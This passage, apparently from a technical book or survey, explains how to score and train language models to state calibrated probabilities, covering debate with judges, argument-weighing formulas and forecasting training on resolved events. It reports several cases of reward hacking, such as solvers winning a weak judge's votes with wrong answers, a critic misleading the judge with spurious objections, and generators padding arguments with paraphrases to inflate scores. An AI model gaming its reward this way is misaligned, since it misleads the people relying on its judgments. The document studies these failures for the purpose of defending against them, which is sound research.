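In the private version, the generator writes its speech and then states its own estimate, hidden from both the judge and the opponent. The judge cannot react to it, so the term λq disappears and stating p is again the best policy. As with the confidence in single sentences, the reward for the number should apply only to the number.

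Without training, these private figures are poor. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening to 83.3% at the end, even though the models had read their opponents' objections. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model debated a copy of itself.

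| Opponent and prompt | Average bet after opening | After closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy; prompt mentions an equally capable opponent | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy; prompt states that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy; both sides see the bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

We can tell that these figures are too high without knowing who won. If the first debater's chance of winning is w, the second's is 1 − w. If they state q₁ and q₂, they overstate their chances by q₁ − w and q₂ − (1 − w). The sum is q₁ + q₂ − 1, which doesn't depend on w. Two debaters who both state 83% therefore overstate their chances by a combined 66 percentage points. Their average Brier reward is −0.36 whichever of them wins, compared with −0.25 if both had stated 50%.

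Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of bets a logical impossibility, which is a little too strong for a single debate. The debaters placed each bet before reading the opponent's latest speech, so they could both have had good reason to expect to win, like two card players who can't see each other's hands. Over many debates, however, the average bet of calibrated debaters equals the share of them who win, which is always one half.

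The proof is useful because it holds whichever side won, as long as each debate has exactly one winner, and the verdicts were unreliable. Prasad and Nguyen had a jury of models pick the winners, but different models disagreed, and the same model could reach different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because two debaters who always state 50% would pass. The test also concerns the chance of winning, but the council wants to know about visits, so the developer could privately ask both advocates for the probability that visits will rise by at least 10%. If two copies of one model have read the same transcript and one states 80% while the other states 45%, the assigned side has influenced the private estimates. Even if they agree, both may be wrong, which only the pedestrian counter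 can show.

If the developer scores the private bets on winning with the Brier reward alone, a debater could earn the full reward by stating 0% and losing on purpose. Adding 1 to the reward for a win prevents this, just as the correctness reward does in question answering.

The assigned side is probably not the only cause of the overconfidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect and were free to change their answers. A model that gave in usually became much more confident, and one that kept its answer did not become less confident. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a model debating hard arithmetic problems averaged 98.1% confidence and 14.4% accuracy. Debate also made confidence less informative in that study: one model's confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it corrected its own work, but only 1.4 points higher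 when it debated. People are overconfident too, though less so. In an older study, American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, with far more variation from one debater to another.

Prompting helps a little. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider why the opponent might win, the average bet rose by only 3 points during the debate, but it started at 67%. Training is the more direct remedy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach debating models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence that other models state. Those models look for an answer together, so it is not yet clear whether they would keep this skill when told to defend one side.

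### Scoring the judge

Michael and colleagues left the debaters' beliefs alone and asked the judge for a probability. Their questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote short passages, and after every round the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. If t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the scores are:

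Judge = log₂(probability on the correct answer) − 0.05t

Debater = log₂(probability the judge gives to the debater's own answer)

The table shows the scores for a judge who has continued twice.

| Judge's final probability for A | Judge, if A is correct | Judge, if B is correct | Debater for A | Debater for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | −0.42 | −2.42 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
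| 95% | −0.17 | −4.42 | −0.07 | −4.32 |

The judge receives the log reward minus a charge that does not depend on the stated probability, so honesty pays. The debaters' scores are the same whichever answer is correct. They reward whatever moves the judge, true or false. (The participants competed for places on leaderboards, and the judges' hourly pay did not depend on the scores.)

For claims about the future, this lets the developer compute the debaters' scores as soon as the debate ends, whereas the judge's score can't be computed until the pedestrian counter's data are available. But the debaters' training is only as good as the judge.

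Debate therefore relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A debater who only wants to win may still reveal useful information. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) describes a hypothetical politician who is more impressed by examples from countries whose names have seven letters. Even this arbitrary preference favours the side with more examples to choose from.

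The method worked well with skilled human debaters, compared with using a single adviser who argues for one answer and is wrong half the time.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy | Judge's average score | Judge's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| One person | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no significant difference between debate and a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge in 40% of cases.

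Stating 50% at the start and stopping scores −1, which beats the average in every row except the first. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of these low scores. A judge who is right 78% of the time and always states 78% would average −0.76, and the penalty in the GPT-4 debates was at most 0.19. Most of the remaining shortfall must therefore come from confidence that did not match the judges' accuracy. Even in the human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

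### Stronger and trained debaters

Later models made better debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about the same kind of stories. The debating model drafted 16 versions of each speech, and another model selected the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with a single adviser, while model judges were 76% and 54% accurate. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. Debaters were also more convincing when they defended the correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar advantage for models that argue for what they believe.

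The experiments with stories may overstate how much debate helps, because the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on nine kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat the single adviser on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only where the debaters had such a text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let one debater choose its side. That choice shows which answer the model rates as more likely, but not by how much. Judges accepted wrong choices less often when an opponent argued against them.

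In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win, which none of the work above did. Their debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, debated copies of itself about the stories. They first fine-tuned the judge, a version of GPT-4, because its stated probabilities were overconfident and it sided with a single adviser 72% of the time. Training the debaters then raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points without using any correct answers. Training single advisers in the same way did not improve accuracy.

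Each debater's reward was the probability the judge gave its answer. A debater trained on the logarithm of that probability did slightly worse, winning 41% of its debates against the one trained on the probability itself. Rewarding a judge with the probability itself would teach it to overstate its confidence, but this isn't a problem for a debater, which isn't reporting a belief.

Little of the benefit came from refutation. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read two one-sided cases written independently, compared with 77% for debate. A developer who wants a better-informed judge could therefore get most of the gain by generating a case for each side separately.

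Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a larger model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution by voting eight times on whether it was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to win votes with wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

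In early runs, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words solved the problem but cut off some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

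Human judges seem to benefit from debate more reliably than model judges do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the mean squared error of people's probabilities fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after they heard a single adviser. Always stating 50% gives an error of 0.25, so people did better than that only after a debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who trains on such verdicts will still have to use a model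 as the judge, and should first check its probabilities on claims with known outcomes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical design that tests a debater's own probabilities. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. If the prover can't find an error, the estimator wins.

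The estimator's best defence is to state probabilities in which the prover cannot find a consistent error, which is close to what a proper scoring rule rewards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation. However, a sound argument can lose if its conclusion depends on small differences in the probabilities. The theorem also assumes idealised debaters and a person who can settle the final subclaim.

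### Computing the verdict from weighed arguments

An argumentative language model, such as the one Freedman and colleagues trained, computes a verdict without a judge. It rates each argument for or against a claim and combines the ratings into a strength for the claim. In the usual version, the verdict is "true" if the strength is at least 0.5. *MArgE* (2025) extends this version to several models working together. The side an argument's author had to take no longer matters, because the method always prompts for arguments on both sides and the author doesn't state a confidence in the conclusion.

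Take the claim that visits to Mill Street will rise by at least 10%. Suppose the model finds two arguments in favour, that visits rose after a similar closure in the next town (rated 0.7) and that people stay longer in quiet streets (0.5). It finds one against, that drivers will go to the retail park instead (0.6). The most common formula, which Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out in full, multiplies together the shortfalls from 1 on each side and compares the two products:

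Balance = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25

The claim starts at a neutral 0.5. A positive balance moves it that fraction of the way towards 1, and a negative one moves it towards 0:

Strength = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.625

The developer can score this number. The Brier reward is −(0.625 − 1)² = −0.14 if the counter records the rise and −0.39 if it doesn't. The developer can't score the ratings this way, because "This argument is 70% compelling" isn't a forecast of an event that will either happen or not. The next town's records can show whether visits rose there, but the rating also covers how relevant that town is to Mill Street.

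The score for the verdict cannot determine the ratings indirectly either. If the two supporting arguments had ratings of 0.25 and 0.8, the product would still be 0.15 and the strength still 0.625. These ratings would give a reader a very different answer about which argument contributes more, but both sets of ratings would receive the same score on this claim whatever the outcome.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared ways of producing the ratings by scoring the resulting verdicts, which requires a known answer only for the main claim. They tested three fairly small models on three sets of 500 claims with four variants of the method, for a total of 36 configurations. Asking the model directly for a rating gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 configurations and the best Brier score in 18. Methods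 such as LUQ, which compare several generated versions of an argument, took more computation and usually did worse, though they ran each configuration only once.

The starting value also made a large difference. On one set of claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.6% when each claim started at the model's own estimate instead of 0.5. The verdict then depends partly on that estimate, which the listed arguments do not explain.

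Han and colleagues found the same dependence when they asked models to predict the results of real debates and court cases. The standard argumentative method was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74.4% for asking the model directly. Their own version builds the arguments around what each speaker said and takes its starting value from a model designed to output probabilities. It reached 78.4%, but the probability model alone reached 77.0%. The models were mostly predicting who had persuaded an audience or a court, which is not the same as who was right.

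Freedman and colleagues gained little from training the generator, but they improved accuracy more by training a separate model to rate the arguments. The formula for the verdict's strength is differentiable, so they could adjust the ratings by backpropagating the squared error between that strength and its target (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one). For true and false claims, this amounts to the Brier reward. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 67.7% on the first test set, and accuracy averaged over the three verdicts rose from 40.6% to 46.0% on the second. A model fine-tuned to give the verdict directly reached 65.9% and 44.6%. Using the trained generator as well did not improve accuracy further.

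The better verdicts did not come with better ratings. Freedman and colleagues checked whether the ratings followed an expected order of quality among arguments for the same claim. The rank correlation was 0.88 when they simply asked the model for ratings, and 0.71 for the trained model that did best on the first test set. Training on the order as well raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on that test set fell back to 58.4%. A developer can therefore justify the verdict by its score, but should not present the individual ratings to the council as measurements of the arguments' strength.

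If the generator's reward depended on the formula, the generator could also exploit it easily, because the formula counts every argument as new evidence, even a paraphrase. Adding a paraphrase of the argument about the next town, also rated 0.7, raises the strength of the claim from 0.625 to 0.678. Ten such paraphrases bring it to almost 0.7, the highest strength that supporting arguments can produce against this one objection. Repetition would lower the Brier reward on claims that turn out false, but the generator could still use it to raise its score with little effort on claims it already expects to be true. The developer should merge arguments that rest on the same evidence before applying the formula.

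## Training on events that have already resolved

No one can calculate a Brier reward for a private confidence or a computed verdict until the outcome is known. The claim that visits to Mill Street will rise by at least 10% resolves a year after the closure, and training requires thousands of claims. Developers of forecasting models avoid most of the wait by using events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the model's training data. A model whose data end in December 2024 has to forecast events in spring 2025 without knowing their outcomes, which the developer can look up.

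### The procedure

Suppose another town closed its high street in March 2025 and counted visitors for a year. In December 2026, a developer turns this into a question with a source, a period and a threshold: will the town's counter record at least 10% more visits in the year after the closure than in the year before? The developer picks a forecast date, say 1 February 2025, and gathers news articles published before that date. The model reads the question and the articles and writes several separate answers, each giving reasons and ending in a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome, and the training update makes the model more likely to produce the better-scoring answers, including the reasons in them.

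The forecast date limits which articles the model is given, and the cut-off of its training data limits which events that data covers, so that neither source reveals the outcome. In this example the cut-off has to fall before March 2025, because a later model's training data may cover the first months of counting. Claims that take a year to resolve therefore need a model that is well over a year out of date. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that older models forecast less well and lack recent background knowledge.

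They also suggest training on older events that models have memorized poorly, such as the results of comparisons between two things. Wen and colleagues, whom they cite, tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Existing models did no better than chance, although they had learned about the individual papers. After training on 7,000 pairs, a model picked the right idea 77% of the time in later cases. Whether Mill Street or Bridge Street gained more visitors would be a similar question. Nobody has yet shown that such training improves forecasting in general.

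### A small model trained on market questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. The price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between the opening and the scheduled close of betting, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained the model with the Brier reward.

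Some answers contained no readable probability. In training these scored −1, the same as certainty in the wrong outcome, so the model could never gain by leaving the number out. In the evaluation they scored −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. The harsher score is right for training because an overconfident model can average less than −0.25, and under the milder rule it would do better by giving no readable probability. An argument generator needs a similar rule for claims it makes without a number.

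In a second round, the researchers added roughly 100,000 machine-written questions. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. ReMax is a training method that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and the modified GRPO omits one step of the usual calculation.

| Forecaster | Brier reward | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | −0.215 | 0.089 |
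| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | −0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | −0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | −0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax model beat o1, a far larger model and one of the strongest of its time, but it did not beat the crowd. It would have averaged −0.039 per question with the market price as a baseline.

The model's forecasts still contained information that the price lacked. In a simulation, betting one share on every question made a profit of $52 on $433 staked. Nearly all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. If the same holds for argument generators, readers should take a generator's disagreement with the crowd more seriously when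 the crowd is uncertain than when it is confident.

### Why forecasts drift to 0% and 100%

When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model output a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although its reasoning described the chance as "almost zero".

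A proper score should discourage this, but GRPO alters the score before using it. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division stabilises training by keeping updates to a similar size from one question to the next, but it also changes which forecast does best.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's four forecasts are 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The middle columns show each forecast's Brier reward minus the group average.

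| Forecast | If it happens | If it does not | Average over many such events | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 | −0.73 |
| 60% | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 | +0.09 |
| 70% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 | +0.31 |
| 90% | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 | +0.33 |

Before the division, the honest forecast of 70% earns the highest average reward. But the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.13 if the event happens and 0.24 if it does not, because most of the forecasts are above 50% and squared error grows faster the further a forecast is from the outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the gains when the event happens more than the penalties when it does not, and the 90% forecast ends up with the highest average.

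Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, give a formula for the probability that the update then favours. It weights the chance of each outcome by one over the spread of the rewards for that outcome:

Favoured probability = (0.7 / 0.13) / (0.7 / 0.13 + 0.3 / 0.24) = 0.81

As the forecasts climb, the two spreads move further apart, and the favoured probability climbs with them.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already traced the problem to this step for yes-or-no outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the log reward to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was 67% and 68%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several outcomes. In their training runs, the division worsened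 both the Brier and the log score and left accuracy about the same.

Leaving out the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts in the Polymarket experiment from 39.3% to 7.9%. The model then began mixing Chinese into its English and writing gibberish. Penalties for these faults and for giving no explanation made such responses less common in the larger run, where 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

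Repetition is another possible cause of drift. Each event has only one outcome, so a model that sees the same question many times scores best by memorising 0% or 100% for it, whatever probability the evidence justified beforehand. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed the model each question once, in chronological order.

### Writing questions from the news

Prediction markets have too few questions for training on a large scale. Most are also yes-or-no questions, which poor reasoning often gets right by luck. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions generated from 248,321 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article, each with background, a source, a deadline and a short answer, and a second model checked and edited the questions. One question was who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister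 by 17 July 2025.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from the articles | 744,963 |
| About the future, with one clear answer in the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Answer no longer given away in the wording | 150,500 |
| Numerical and other unsuitable answers removed | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions helped more than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the leaked answers. Creating the training set cost about $2,200.

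The researchers then compared three rewards. The one they call the Brier score already includes one correctness reward, so it is the same as RLCR. Their own proposal adds a second correctness reward.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Expected reward at honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 1 | 0 | p |
| Correctness + Brier | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p² |
| Twice correctness + Brier | 2 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p + p² |

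Rewarding correctness alone led to poor calibration. With the reward in the middle row, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. On a hard question, its best guess might have a 5% chance of being right. If the model states 5% confidence, that guess earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". Slight overconfidence can make the guess do worse than "Unknown", because the expected reward is q(2p − q), where q is the stated confidence and p is the chance of being right. This is negative once q is more than twice p. At a stated confidence of 12%, the guess averages −0.0024.

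The second correctness reward raises these two averages to 0.0525 and 0.0476, so guessing is worthwhile again and honesty still earns the highest average reward. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, accuracy was the highest of the three, and the score for confidence was as good as before.

The final model had 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets not used in training, it scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times its size. But GPT-OSS-120B scored clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers trained the model on their questions five times and it stayed calibrated, so repetition is not always harmful.

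Their filter for answer types removed more than half of the remaining questions, including those with numerical answers, so it would also remove questions about pedestrian counts and journey times. A developer adapting the method to arguments can keep such questions by turning them into yes-or-no questions about whether the number exceeds a threshold. The converted questions are also useful for training, because training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

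The other finding is that training had mixed effects on consistency. One measure of conflict between the probability of "A and B" and the probabilities of its parts fell by 75%, but conflict between a claim and its negation rose by 46%. A generator with this fault might give 70% to "visits will rise" in a case for the closure and 45% to "visits will not rise" in a case against it, so the developer should test both wordings.

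### Frozen news, live questions and repeated forecasts

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used one model to forecast and a separate one to settle the questions. The second model had access to later news but not to the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise without favouring any particular answer. The researchers discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence and trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the log reward on 5,120 questions. On 293 Metaculus questions, the trained model's average Brier reward rose from −0.247, about the same as always stating 50%, to −0.179, and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

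*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet. At 8 pm each day, the system asks a model about 500 events due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and states its probabilities, and the system stores everything it wrote. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, uses them to compute Brier rewards and updates the model. Three small models generally improved in accuracy and calibration over eight days. The outcomes can't leak because they don't exist yet, but the questions have to resolve within a day, and the system dropped 36% of them because it found no outcome in time.

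Ye and colleagues create several training tasks from each past event by asking about it on different dates. The model searches a dated news archive again for each date, and they score every forecast against the final outcome. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Accuracy on later events rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, compared with 47.2% when they trained on one date per event. The gain over single-date training was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. For Mill Street, the generator could write an argument before the council's vote, another on the day of the closure and a third six months later, and all three could be scored against the same pedestrian count.

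### How outcomes leak

All training on past events depends on hiding the outcome from the model, and search engines' date filters do not reliably hide it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

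The leaks had several causes:

- **Edited pages.** A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** An article from 2016 carried a box about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about a war by 2024.

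El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages. Its average Brier reward was −0.24 with clean pages and −0.11 with pages that contained strong evidence or the answer. For all 93 questions in the test, a page had revealed the answer, so the effect on an average question would be smaller.

Search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves don't, because a search engine ranks old pages using what people have since found important. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Chandak and colleagues avoided web search and instead used monthly snapshots of the news, stopping a month before each question resolved.

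The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. If a developer collects only questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a town will close its high street before 2035, the answer must be yes, since "no" could not be known until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and 10% in another, were trivial for this reason. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now. Questions written from news reports have a related weakness. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand.

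Finally, the model may have memorized the outcome in pretraining. Developers don't guarantee the cut-off dates they publish, so the model's release date is a safer limit. Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after their model's release. Chandak and colleagues trained on events from before their model's release and tested on later ones.

Even a faint memory of the outcome distorts the score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as a shift from the leak-free forecast towards the outcome. If the leak-free forecast is 60% and the event happened, a shift halfway to the outcome gives 80%. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the reduction that full memory would give.

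The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events from before its cut-off with its scores on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on events from after their cut-offs, and four still scored significantly better on the older half. Models have more information about the period just after their training data end than about later months, which produces the same pattern as leakage. A sudden drop in the score exactly at the cut-off is better evidence of leakage, as is a comparison with a similar model whose data end earlier.

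Leakage inflates the score. In training, it may also make a generator overconfident about events that haven't happened yet, because near-certainty scores well when the articles often contain the answer.

### Which events get into the training set

Every source of questions is skewed toward certain topics or outcomes. According to Chandak and colleagues, the main prediction sites all overrepresent American politics, and Polymarket also overrepresents cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus technology and Kalshi sport. News reports are more likely to cover events that happened than events that, as expected, did not. In the training set that Chandak and colleagues built from news reports, about 65% of the answers are people or places. A generator trained on such questions would get little training on subjects like car parks and empty shops.

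Public statistics would be closer to the claims in many policy arguments. Lee and colleagues point to economic databases with about a billion time series, from which a developer could extract hundreds of thousands of questions. But many of these series rise and fall together, so a thousand questions from one boom year contain much less information than a thousand independent questions. A model trained on them may learn little more than to predict increases. Questions about street closures would have the same problem if the closures all took place in one warm summer.

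### Models and human forecasters

In the most recent of these comparisons, Ye and colleagues tested models on Polymarket events from March to May 2026, and every model still had a lower average log score than the crowd. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, typically gave the actual outcome about 30% less probability than the crowd did. The model the researchers trained gave it about a third less, compared with about half less before training. The models could search only an archive of news articles, while bettors could use any source.

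This test does not settle how AI compares with expert forecasters in late 2026, because it included none of the strongest models now available and compared models with a betting crowd rather than experts. Lee and colleagues report a direct comparison, from the summer of 2024, between models and superforecasters, who are selected for their outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters' average Brier reward was −0.096, the best model's was −0.122, and the median public forecast's was −0.121. Models had been improving with each generation, so the gap between the best model and the superforecasters is now mainly of historical interest.

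A model whose forecasts match the crowd's may have copied them. Paleka and colleagues note that the odds on many questions are available online long before the event, and *FutureWorld* allows its models to access such odds. If scored against a crowd baseline, an argument generator would earn no credit for this copying.

### Reasons that count only through the number

In these experiments, the reasoning before a forecast affects the reward only through the final number, apart from safeguards such as the penalty for gibberish. *Future-as-Label* states that the scoring program receives only the probability, while the update applies to every word of the reasoning. Suppose one answer bases its 80% on visitor counts from three similar towns and another bases the same 80% on an invented survey. If visits rise, training reinforces both answers equally.

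Over many questions, training should favor sound reasons because they lead to more accurate probabilities. But a model can also improve its probabilities without improving its reasons. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues gave the same articles to the model before and after training. After training, its squared error, summed over the possible outcomes, was about 0.06 lower. More than half of this reduction (0.035) remained when neither version saw any articles, so that part cannot have come from better use of the evidence. Better searching also reduced the error, but only by 0.011 to 0.016.

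Lee and colleagues contrast forecasting with mathematics, where a model can hardly reach the right answer through unsound steps. In forecasting, an unsupported probability near 0% or 100% often earns a high reward. Reading the model's reasons does not fully solve this problem, because reasoning can be coherent and still not support its conclusion, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Chandak and colleagues excluded long-form forecasts from their work because it is unclear how to grade them.

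Lee and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to have another model judge the reasoning, which would bring back a quality rating that favours assertive text. The second suits arguments better. The model also answers related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the polls in October as well as whether that candidate will win. For the town that closed its high street in March 2025, the developer could score the generator on the car park, the empty shops and the bus passengers as well as on the visits. The invented survey would then lower the reward too, if the generator had to list it as a claim with its own probability. There would still be no outcome against which to score the step from these claims to the 80%.

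## Claims that resolve late, never, or because of the argument

Training on past events works only for claims whose outcomes are already on record. The case for closing Mill Street might also contain claims like these:

> The street will still be car-free in 2040 (60%). Traffic was the main reason shoppers deserted it (80%). If the council closes the street, visits will rise by at least 10% (70%). The council will vote for the closure (75%).

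The first claim resolves too late to be useful in training, and the second will never resolve. The third is void if the council keeps the street open, and the fourth may come true because councillors have read the argument. Researchers have proposed ways around all four problems, but each has a weakness that a generator could learn to exploit.

### Late claims

Instead of waiting until 2040, the developer could ask a crowd of forecasters about the claim in a year and treat their probability, m, as the outcome. The reward is then −(q − m)², which is highest on average when q equals the generator's expected value of m. If the crowd reasons well and by then has all the information the generator has now, its forecast may differ from the generator's, but not in a predictable direction. The generator's expected value of m is then its own honest probability. Unlike a baseline, this crowd should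 have more information than the generator.

If the crowd is predictably wrong, the generator learns to repeat its mistake. A generator that estimates 60% but predicts that the crowd will say 45% scores best by stating 45%.

The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a betting market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took far longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the review points out that this is no evidence for paying by final prices, because the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets.

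Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested a method in which forecasters know from the start that their pay will depend on other people's forecasts. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into independent groups and pays each forecaster according to how close they come to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and judge well should try to be accurate, because that group's median is likely to be close to the truth.

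In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group took part in a lottery. The table gives the median person's error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower figures are better.

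| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

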